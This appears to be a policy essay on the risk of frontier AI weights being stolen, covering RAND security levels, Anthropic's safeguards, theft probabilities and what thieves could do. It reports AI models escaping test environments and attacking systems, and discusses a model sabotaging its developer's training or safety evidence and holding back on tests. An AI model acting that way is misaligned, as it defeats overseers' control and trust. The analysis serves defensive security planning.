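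A developer that regrets opening its fine-tuning service can close it, as OpenAI is doing. It can't reverse a release of weights, so it needs to run the full malicious fine-tuning test before releasing them. Theft is just as irreversible, and the developer doesn't choose when it happens. A thief can fine-tune the weights even if the developer has never sold fine-tuning, so a restrictive access policy is no reason to leave thieves out of the assessment. Whether to include them depends on how likely they are to get past the developer's security.

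## How the chance of weight theft depends on security

Defences that stop an amateur hacker may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, so whether an attacker could obtain a company's model weights depends on who the attacker is.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the money, skill and staff behind them, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

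| Security level | Attacks it should stop, besides those in the rows above |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers, and low-priority attacks by capable groups |
| SL3 | Attacks by major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
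| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a leading state appears in two of them. It can run more than 100 standard operations a year but can give only a few targets its full attention.

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- abusing people's logins
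- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring staff

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real organisations. A thief may need only one working method, so a company with excellent software security is still badly protected if it leaves a spare copy of its weights poorly guarded. RAND's experts thought eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that prepared only for criminals might overlook those eight.

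The higher levels interfere more with a developer's work. SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere, and it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the developer lets fewer people reach the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. SL4 requires special hardware and four independent layers of security. At SL5, weights that customers are not using stay on a completely isolated network, behind eight layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

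RAND does not assign probabilities to the security levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely thwart" the class of attacks it is meant to stop, while one at SL5 could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about defending against states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority.

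### Who Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic expects the standard to stop theft by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored programmes that attack many targets with generic techniques.

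It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic left them out because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. It also left out insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which is also meant to protect against insiders who work with the weights. Anthropic still added some protection against them. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. This should stop one dishonest employee more often than two who cooperate.

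Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying weights the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second but 144 days at one megabit per second, which would give the company far more time to notice the theft. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025. They offer no protection against someone who carries the weights out on a storage device.

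These were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic had 5.2 per cent of its staff working on security or closely related tasks, and it also hired outside auditors and testers. These figures indicate effort, but they don't measure how often a capable criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

### Plans to keep out states

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research would also count. Anthropic recommends the same security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

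Anthropic does not promise to follow this advice unilaterally. It plans to fund "moonshot" research projects on protecting models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees.

SL4 may be too low for Anthropic's aim of denying significant help to groups backed by the most powerful states. RAND's SL4 is designed to stop those states' standard operations, while SL5 is reserved for their few top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

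Anthropic partly answers this by exempting states bound by a credible safety regime from the list of likely thieves. Its chief executive still describes coordination with China as something to pursue, so the exemption is of little use for now. A better defence of SL4 is that developers may be able to reach it sooner, but that makes it an intermediate target, and the remaining risk from a determined state still has to be counted.

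Anthropic has since put more people and time into security. After its models broke into real computer systems during testing, it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it.

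The company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Delaying training is a sensible way to reduce the risk of theft, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Its value depends on which security measures Anthropic can build in six weeks, and RAND expected some of the most demanding ones to take years. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His estimate is about the pace of research, which continues during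 the delay. It doesn't measure how much harder the weights will be to steal.

### Where developers stand at the end of 2026

Most public evidence about developers' security comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which were designed to stop criminals and most employees from stealing model weights. It also acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including preventing theft. OpenAI has announced that it strengthened the protection of Astra's weights, but the announcement doesn't show which attackers the company can now keep out.

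Outsiders don't have enough public information to place OpenAI, Google or Anthropic on RAND's scale with confidence. RAND's 2024 finding that SL5 was out of reach was about the available technology, not any particular company. Anthropic's decision to fund unconventional research on stopping the best-resourced attackers suggests that the problem remains unsolved.

Anthropic's account of its security is most consistent with a level around SL3, with a gap in protection against insiders who can access the weights. Anthropic may have closed some of that gap since 2025. Nothing it has published supports assuming that it could reliably stop a state that targeted it. An evaluator should assume that other developers have no more security than they can demonstrate.

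A company also has to protect more than its own offices. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment let Claude models reach the internet. Nobody stole weights, but a similar mistake at a company that holds a copy of the weights could be much more serious.

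### Known leaks of model weights

RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, so the leaks are better evidence about the risks of sharing a model than about hackers' ability to break in.

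There appears to be no public report of anyone hacking into a leading developer and stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is some evidence that criminals haven't done so, since they often reveal a theft by selling what they took or demanding a ransom. It is much weaker evidence about states. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

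The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five developers each face a 10 per cent chance of theft per year. Over three years, the chance that none of them loses a model is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. If only one theft in three becomes public, the chance that no theft becomes public in that time is about 60 per cent.

### Copied outputs and stolen research methods

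Two other kinds of copying are easy to confuse with weight theft, but they give the attacker different things and call for different defences.

| What the attacker takes | What the attacker gains | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, ready to run and alter | Security around every copy |
| Outputs | Training material for another model, which may learn some of the same abilities | Limits on use and monitoring of accounts |
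| Research methods | Ways to build better models, given enough chips, data and engineers | Restricting who knows what |

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about large-scale distillation, in which a copier trains another model on a model's answers. They said that six AI firms based in China had used it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

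RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but evaluators shouldn't count the six firms as weight thieves. Each firm would have a different, possibly weaker model, trained on answers that had passed through the developer's safeguards. Better protection for the weights wouldn't have stopped the firms. The warning does show that well-resourced organisations want these models' capabilities. It also suggests that some can get part of those capabilities without stealing the weights, which may make theft less attractive.

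Research methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across documents, code and researchers' memories, and an employee could give away an important idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover research methods, with 44 kinds of attack and a separate set of five security levels.

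Stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model in the long run. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state with its own chips and engineers could use a stolen method in every later model it trained. A criminal gang usually couldn't, although it might sell the method. Some cheap techniques for improving a finished model would also help small groups.

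For danger thresholds, stolen methods matter most when the state that stole them also has the weights, because it could then fine-tune the model with something close to the developer's own skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 but its methods only at SL2. In that case, an evaluator who assumes that a state has stolen the weights should also assume that it knows the methods.

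### How the risk builds up over time

A yearly chance of theft understates the risk to a model that a developer keeps for several years. If the chance is 10 per cent each year, the chance of no theft in three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the chance of at least one theft is about 27 per cent. In general, a yearly chance p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years.

| Chance of theft in one year | Over three years | Over five years |
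|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% |

The formula assumes that the risk of theft is the same every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. But a developer may be unsure whether its defences work at all. If they are equally likely to be perfect or to allow a 20 per cent yearly risk, the average risk in the first year is still 10 per cent. Each year without a theft then makes it more likely that the defences are perfect, so the total risk is 24 per cent over three years instead of 27, and 45 per cent over ten years instead of 65.

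Several developers may also have similarly capable models. If three companies each face a 10 per cent yearly risk, the chance that at least one loses a model within three years is 61 per cent. A thief who wants such a model can target the company with the weakest security.

Weights need protection from the training stage, since partly trained weights can already be valuable, and a developer may have to protect a model long after it stops selling it. But theft stops adding marginal risk once an equally capable model is free to download. In a passage about the training delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers have released the weights of several of their strongest models.

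If an equivalent open-weight model became freely available after nine months, theft would give someone a real advantage only until then, and a 10 per cent yearly risk of theft would amount to about 8 per cent over that period. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the free model would also be dangerous. It also does not apply to a developer whose model stays well ahead of open-weight ones.

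### When the attackers have AI

RAND's experts rated what each class of attacker could do in 2024. Since then, AI has become good enough at hacking to make the same attacker considerably stronger. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Criminals can't use OpenAI's internal models, but they can download GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits for the software inside Chrome.

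AI may narrow the gap between criminals and states. RAND warns against judging an attack by the full cost of developing its tools, because a state reuses tools it already has and pays little for each additional operation. A criminal group with a capable model might produce new tools cheaply, and it could also attack more often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of theft in a year is about 5 per cent with five independent attempts and about 39 per cent with fifty.

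Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects this to get worse quickly. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He was describing AI acting on its own, but a person who directed such agents would be a far more dangerous thief than a criminal in 2024.

Defenders benefit from AI too. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes to its code, and a developer can have its best model search for weaknesses before releasing it to anyone else. This advantage is greatest against attackers who rely on older or open-weight models, and smaller against a state that has strong models of its own.

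AI also helps attackers more with some routes to the weights than with others. It can find flaws in software and write convincing messages to employees, but it can't physically enter a data centre. An insider who already has permission to access the weights may not need it. A developer that used AI to fix its software would still need physical security and careful limits on access.

The model itself could also steal the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models. A model working inside the company has some of the access that makes human insiders dangerous, so controls on data leaving the company are useful against both.

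Because of these changes, a developer shouldn't claim SL3 just because it has implemented the measures on RAND's 2024 list. The level is defined by the attackers it keeps out, and RAND expected its lists to need correction. If criminals can now do what only states could do in 2024, a company with the 2024 measures may no longer be at SL3.

### Which thief to assume

An estimate of the chance of theft can reasonably start with the weakest class of attacker that the developer's security is not designed to stop. Stronger attackers might also succeed, but weaker ones are usually more numerous and more likely to get in first.

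| Security actually achieved | Thief the evaluator should assume |
|---|---|
| SL1 | A professional hacker, with little money for fine-tuning |
| SL2 | A criminal group or a dishonest employee, with up to millions of dollars |
| SL3 | A state agency, with its own experts and chips |
| SL4 | A leading state that has made this model a top priority |
| SL5 | No thief by default, though a small chance of a state theft remains |

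The table gives the least capable thief that an evaluator must take seriously. At the lower levels, the evaluator should also test for stronger thieves. A gang is more likely than a state to steal the weights from a company at SL2, but a state could do so easily.

For a company like Anthropic in late 2026, the table suggests that the most likely thief is a state or an insider with access to the weights. An ordinary criminal group is less likely, though AI makes that threat harder to dismiss. A developer that has shown only SL2 security should assume that criminals can get the model and may sell or publish their copy.

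The chance of theft also depends on the model. States have little reason to use one of their few top-priority operations to steal a model they can nearly match with a free download, but much more reason to steal one that could speed up their own AI research. A developer may therefore need better security as its models improve, just to keep the chance of theft from rising.

### Acting on probabilities nobody can measure

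These probabilities are guesses, because there are too few known leaks to calculate a rate and nobody knows how many thefts remain secret. RAND's feasibility scores run from 1 to 5 and summarise expert opinion about single steps of an attack, usually against an average technology company with only SL1 security. They were not meant to estimate the chance that someone steals a model from a well-defended developer.

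But evaluators who don't estimate the probability of theft still assume a value for it. Ignoring theft sets it to zero, and assuming the model has been stolen sets it to one. For most combinations of thief and security, a rough range is better than either guess.

A range is often enough for a decision. In the earlier example, with 1,000 deaths at stake, an 80 per cent chance that a thief succeeds and a limit of 50 expected deaths, the risk is acceptable if the chance of theft is below 50 ÷ 800, or 6.25 per cent. If experts put the chance of theft by criminals between 0.5 and 3 per cent, they don't need to agree on a figure, because the whole range is below 6.25 per cent. If they put the chance of theft by a state between 3 and 40 per cent, the developer can't justify using the model on that estimate, because much of the range is above 6.25 per cent. The developer would then need better security,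 or would have to assume that the theft will happen.

Testing can narrow the range of estimates. RAND recommends that developers at SL3 hire elite outside teams to attack them, and that those at SL4 repeatedly try to steal their own weights. If 20 independent and realistic attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 14 per cent. A hundred failures would lower the limit to about 3 per cent. The results apply only to attackers no better than the testers, so they are far more informative about criminals than about states.

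A more serious danger is that a developer will choose a low estimate of the chance of theft because it allows an earlier release. The developer should therefore publish its range of estimates and the class of thief it considered, and show outside reviewers the evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could make such a review possible. If a developer offers no evidence that it can stop a particular class of thief, evaluators should assume that this thief will get the weights.

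## What a thief could do with a research-capable model

The last premise of the argument for assuming theft is that the attacker could cause the harm with the model's help. A model that can do AI research on its own would probably also be highly capable in biology and hacking. A thief could therefore try to use one stolen copy in several ways, but these uses differ in the people, equipment and time they require, and one of the most serious harms could occur without a theft.

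### Weapons help for novices

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model. It added that few employees could steal the model, so leaving them out barely changed the risk. This reasoning suits a threshold about novices. Most novices would fail to make a weapon even with good instructions, so the danger grows with the number who try. A jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people within a day, while a theft initially gives the model to one person or group.

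But that thief can publish the weights, which would permanently give everyone access to a model without safeguards. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the open release of a dangerous model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a novice can misuse the model just as easily whether the developer or a thief released it.

Anthropic compared how likely a universal jailbreak and a theft are, but it should also count how many people get access and for how long. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance each year that a universal jailbreak circulates, that 1,000 people misuse it, and that the developer fixes it after half a month. The expected access is 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.5, or 400 person-months. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of theft, one thief in five publishes the weights, 10,000 people use them, and an equally capable free model appears six months later. The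 expected access is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 × 6, or 600 person-months. In this invented case, theft contributes more of the risk even though the jailbreak is 80 times as likely as a published theft.

The result depends heavily on how many thieves would publish the model. A state would usually keep a stolen model to itself, because publishing it would also help the state's rivals. A criminal group would probably prefer to sell it. An employee who believed that powerful AI should belong to everyone might well publish it. Some of the employees best placed to do so are insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025.

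Novices would also need somewhere to run a published model. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about twenty large processors, so most novices would have to buy access from someone who hosted it. The police could close such a business, but another could open using the same model file.

Anthropic's 2026 policy counts both routes. For models that could help novices make known weapons, it suggests modest precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the outside software that staff install and update. That fits a harm in which the thief matters mainly as a supplier of the model to others. Evaluators should assume that the novice has a copy whose refusals someone else has removed, but lacks the budget or skill to retrain it.

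### Weapons and cyberattacks by capable groups

Theft is more useful to a group that plans a long project. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons in question could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Such a team might need the model's help for months, from design through testing to dispersal, so it would benefit from a copy that the developer can't cut off. The team could also fine-tune that copy on its own results.

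A team with a few million dollars probably couldn't break into a developer with good security, so it would have to buy a copy of the weights or find an insider. Evaluators can describe this team fairly precisely: several trained scientists, a fine-tuning budget well below the cost of the whole project, and weights obtained from someone else.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. These attackers have the skill to use a stolen model immediately and don't need a laboratory. But they can also download strong models legally. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, for roughly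 $1,000 each. Stealing a closed model would help only with attacks that open models couldn't carry out.

### Sabotage by the model itself

Anthropic noted in 2025 that an AI can sabotage its developer from inside without anyone stealing it. The 2026 policy ties this harm to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal covertly. A developer might use such a model to write training code, run experiments and check the safety of the next model. This work would give the model access that a thief would spend months trying to get. If the model had goals its developer did not intend, it could alter how its successors were trained, or tamper with the evidence about whether they were safe.

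The right reference actor here is therefore the model itself. It has its own capabilities, the access the developer has granted it, the share of the company's computers it runs on, and the time until someone notices. Better protection against hackers would barely affect it.

A thief supplies the bad intention, so evaluators considering theft need to know only what the model can do. A model acting on its own would sabotage its developer only if it were both able and inclined to, so evaluators must also assess its inclinations. Anthropic accordingly lists evidence that a model cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or manipulate. It also lists practical barriers, including code review, monitoring and limits on which systems a model can reach.

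To judge what a model is inclined to do, evaluators need to observe the version the company uses. A helpful-only model fine-tuned for weapons work is a poor guide because the fine-tuning may have changed its inclinations. Fine-tuning still helps them measure ability. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and training a model directly on a task is one way to find out whether it has been holding back.

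A malicious employee could also do harm without stealing the weights. Internal tools are often less restricted than the public product, and an employee could direct thousands of copies of the model on the company's computers. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy with controls strong enough that even the chief executive would struggle to get around it.

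### An automated research staff for a rival

A stolen copy seems more valuable for automated AI research than for any other harm. If a model could replace a developer's researchers, a rival that stole it would get an automated research staff without paying for the training or waiting for it to finish.

The rival could put this staff to work on its own next model. It could also use them in the other fields Anthropic mentions, including energy, robotics and weapons development, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. Criminal groups would have little use for a thousand AI researchers, so the relevant thief is a state or a large company. An American competitor has plenty of computing power but would risk prosecution, and many of its employees would have to keep the secret. A company protected by its government would face less risk.

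Theft could also make the model's developer less restrained. Anthropic has promised that if it has a model this capable and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor stole the model and Anthropic found out, that lead might disappear, and with it the extra time for alignment research.

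### The computing power a thief would need

A stolen model is not much use for research unless the thief has the chips to run it and test the ideas it produces. China, the rival American developers worry about most, has far less AI computing power than the United States.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about one-seventh the performance of a current Nvidia chip, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

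The gap between individual sites is nearly as large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The paper identifies only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest.

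A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger. Stealing the finished weights would save a Chinese developer that time, so the shortage of chips makes theft more attractive. The shortage would also limit what the developer could do with the model afterwards.

Running the copies would be easier than also giving them the computing power that AI research needs for experiments. If the stolen model were the size of Kimi K3, Horinger could hold very roughly 4,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 57,000. Each copy could usually work on several tasks at once. But a site filled with copies would have no computing power left for experiments.

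In a simple model of research, the pace of progress is proportional to Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the relative importance of labour. If stolen weights multiplied the thief's labour by ten but left computing power unchanged, research would go about 3.2 times as fast if both inputs were equally important (a = 0.5), and only 1.6 times as fast if computing power mattered much more (a = 0.2). Nobody knows the right value of a, though Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

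Other evidence suggests a smaller computing gap. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, puts China's share of global computing capacity at 21 per cent and America's at 46 per cent, a ratio of little more than two to one (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). But these figures cover all computing, most of which is unsuitable for training large models.

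Rented chips are a better reason to doubt that the gap is as wide as Huawei's production implies. Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. If each Huawei chip is worth half to three-quarters of an H100, the company's entire 2026 output would also equal roughly 1 million H100s. A state could rent some of the foreign capacity through companies that appeared unconnected to it, but it would then have to put stolen weights on another company's machines, where someone might discover them.

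Renting chips may soon become harder. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government and American AI companies acted in November against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. If these measures work, a thief will have less computing power, but China will have more reason to steal a model because the legal and semi-legal ways of keeping up will be closed off.

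### Know-how and later versions

The thief would also lack much of the developer's knowledge and software. The developer's researchers know which experiments failed, how to keep a large training run stable and which internal tools the model was trained to use. Without the original software, a stolen model might perform well below its best for weeks or months. Stealing the research methods too would remove part of this handicap, and a model able to do AI research could help the thief work out some of what was still missing.

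A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer trains a better one. If the thief only used the model, the advantage would last until something equally good became available for free. But a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to help build a successor, and then a successor to that. The benefit of one theft could therefore outlast the stolen model, which makes AI research different from the other harms.

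A state with many chips, its own AI developers and a weaker model therefore gains the most. A small state with excellent spies but few chips would gain much less, unless it passed the weights to an ally.

### The case for SL5

Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In an online discussion of a proposed safety plan, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for protecting the weights to the higher SL5 standard once AI makes AI research ten times as fast. Soon afterwards, he would want the same level of protection for research methods and against unauthorised use of the developer's own computers. He thought the industry was not on track to achieve this.

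The unauthorised use he is concerned about would remove one of the thief's main limits. A foreign agency that secretly ran its weapons research on the developer's own cluster wouldn't need a copy of the weights or its own chips.

Greenblatt distinguished between a tenfold increase in progress and a tenfold increase in research labour. He conceded that state-proof security might not be the top priority if only labour increased and progress depended mostly on other things. He would still want SL5, because he considered even that much extra labour extraordinary. His concession corresponds to a low value of a in the formula above.

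Greenblatt used "state-proof" to mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. RAND describes such operations as equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Greenblatt added that a developer might soon need to withstand greater efforts.

Another participant, who had worked in formal computer security, thought this was impossible for a file that people used every day. He thought RAND's measures would not provide such protection and overlooked some standard espionage techniques. He also expected no company to accept the isolation and supply-chain controls that SL5 requires. From experience, he predicted that companies would adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. He argued that security strict enough to work would practically shut a developer down and leave the field to a competitor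 that did without it.

He leaned towards preparing for what happens after a theft, but doubted that developers would do that either, because it would mean admitting that their defences were likely to fail.

Neither Greenblatt nor his critic supports treating the weights as safe from a leading state. Greenblatt's target leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft over two years, and if his critic is right, the chance is higher at any level of security a working company would accept. For a model that greatly speeds up AI research, evaluators should therefore put much of their effort into estimating what a state could do with the stolen model and the chips it has.

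### How far behind open-weight models are

All of this assumes that the stolen model is better than what the thief already has. If open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, a thief could wait and download an equivalent, so theft would add little.

The newest measurements support the first part of this objection. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

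Other measures give longer lags. Using its own index of general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In October, it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. AISI estimates that the cybersecurity lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

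Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material from the public tests. Together, the estimates range from about two to ten months.

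A closed model can cross a danger threshold before free models do, even if they lag by only a few months. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If models become able to replace expert virologists somewhere within those 8 points, only the closed model has that ability. AISI points out that defenders can use this interval to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the closed model finds. Defenders would lose that time if a thief published the weights.

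Doubling a developer's lead over free models roughly quadruples the advantage a thief can expect from trying to steal its model. Suppose the chance of theft is h per month and the lead is M months. A theft at the start of the lead gives the thief an advantage for all M months, and one near the end gives almost none, so the average is M ÷ 2. The chance of a theft during the lead is about h × M, so the expected advantage is about h × M² ÷ 2. With a 1 per cent monthly chance of theft, that is about 1.4 days for a three-month lead, 5.4 days for a six-month lead and 22 days for a twelve-month lead.

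The lead that matters to a thief is also longer than the published figures, which count from a closed model's public release. Someone could steal the model while the company was still testing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Three months of internal use before release would turn a three-month lead into a six-month one. The November restrictions could lengthen the lead further. Parekh shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months.

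Faster research would make every month of the lead worth more. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and efficiency together improve ninefold in an ordinary year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. A six-month lead then equals a threefold improvement at the ordinary pace and a ninefold one at the faster pace. The objection from open-weight models is therefore weakest for the models that most need protection from states, and much stronger for a model only slightly better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

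### Marginal and absolute risk

Developers disagree about whether it should count in a model's favour if stealing it would add little to what a thief could already do. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model's safety level to fall if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but other companies' language models did not count. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and argued that a catastrophic risk from other models did not make the same risk from its own acceptable.

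A calculation shows why this position is sensible. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. If one company made its security perfect, that would fall only to 94 per cent. Each company could truthfully say that its own poor security added just 3 percentage points, although together they made a theft almost certain. If all five cut their individual chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 23 per cent.

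Anthropic's 2026 policy responds to the same problem differently. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other AI systems already pose much of the risk.

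If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies on this argument, it must use its published risk report to compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive.

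These conditions make the reasoning visible, but they do not limit the total risk. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have done. For its threshold on new biological weapons, it also suggests measuring a model's help against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's new release can't move a model back below that threshold.

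OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than usual when it assessed gpt-oss, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. But Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases across a series of open-weight releases could add up to a High or Critical level of risk. If the danger threshold is 60 on some test and the best free model scores 40, seven releases that each add 3 points will take the score to 61, even though each developer could accurately describe its own contribution as small.

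Closed models can contribute to the same drift. A closed developer might tolerate weak security because open-weight models are nearly as good, while an open-weight developer might defend its next release by pointing out that customers can already use a better closed model.

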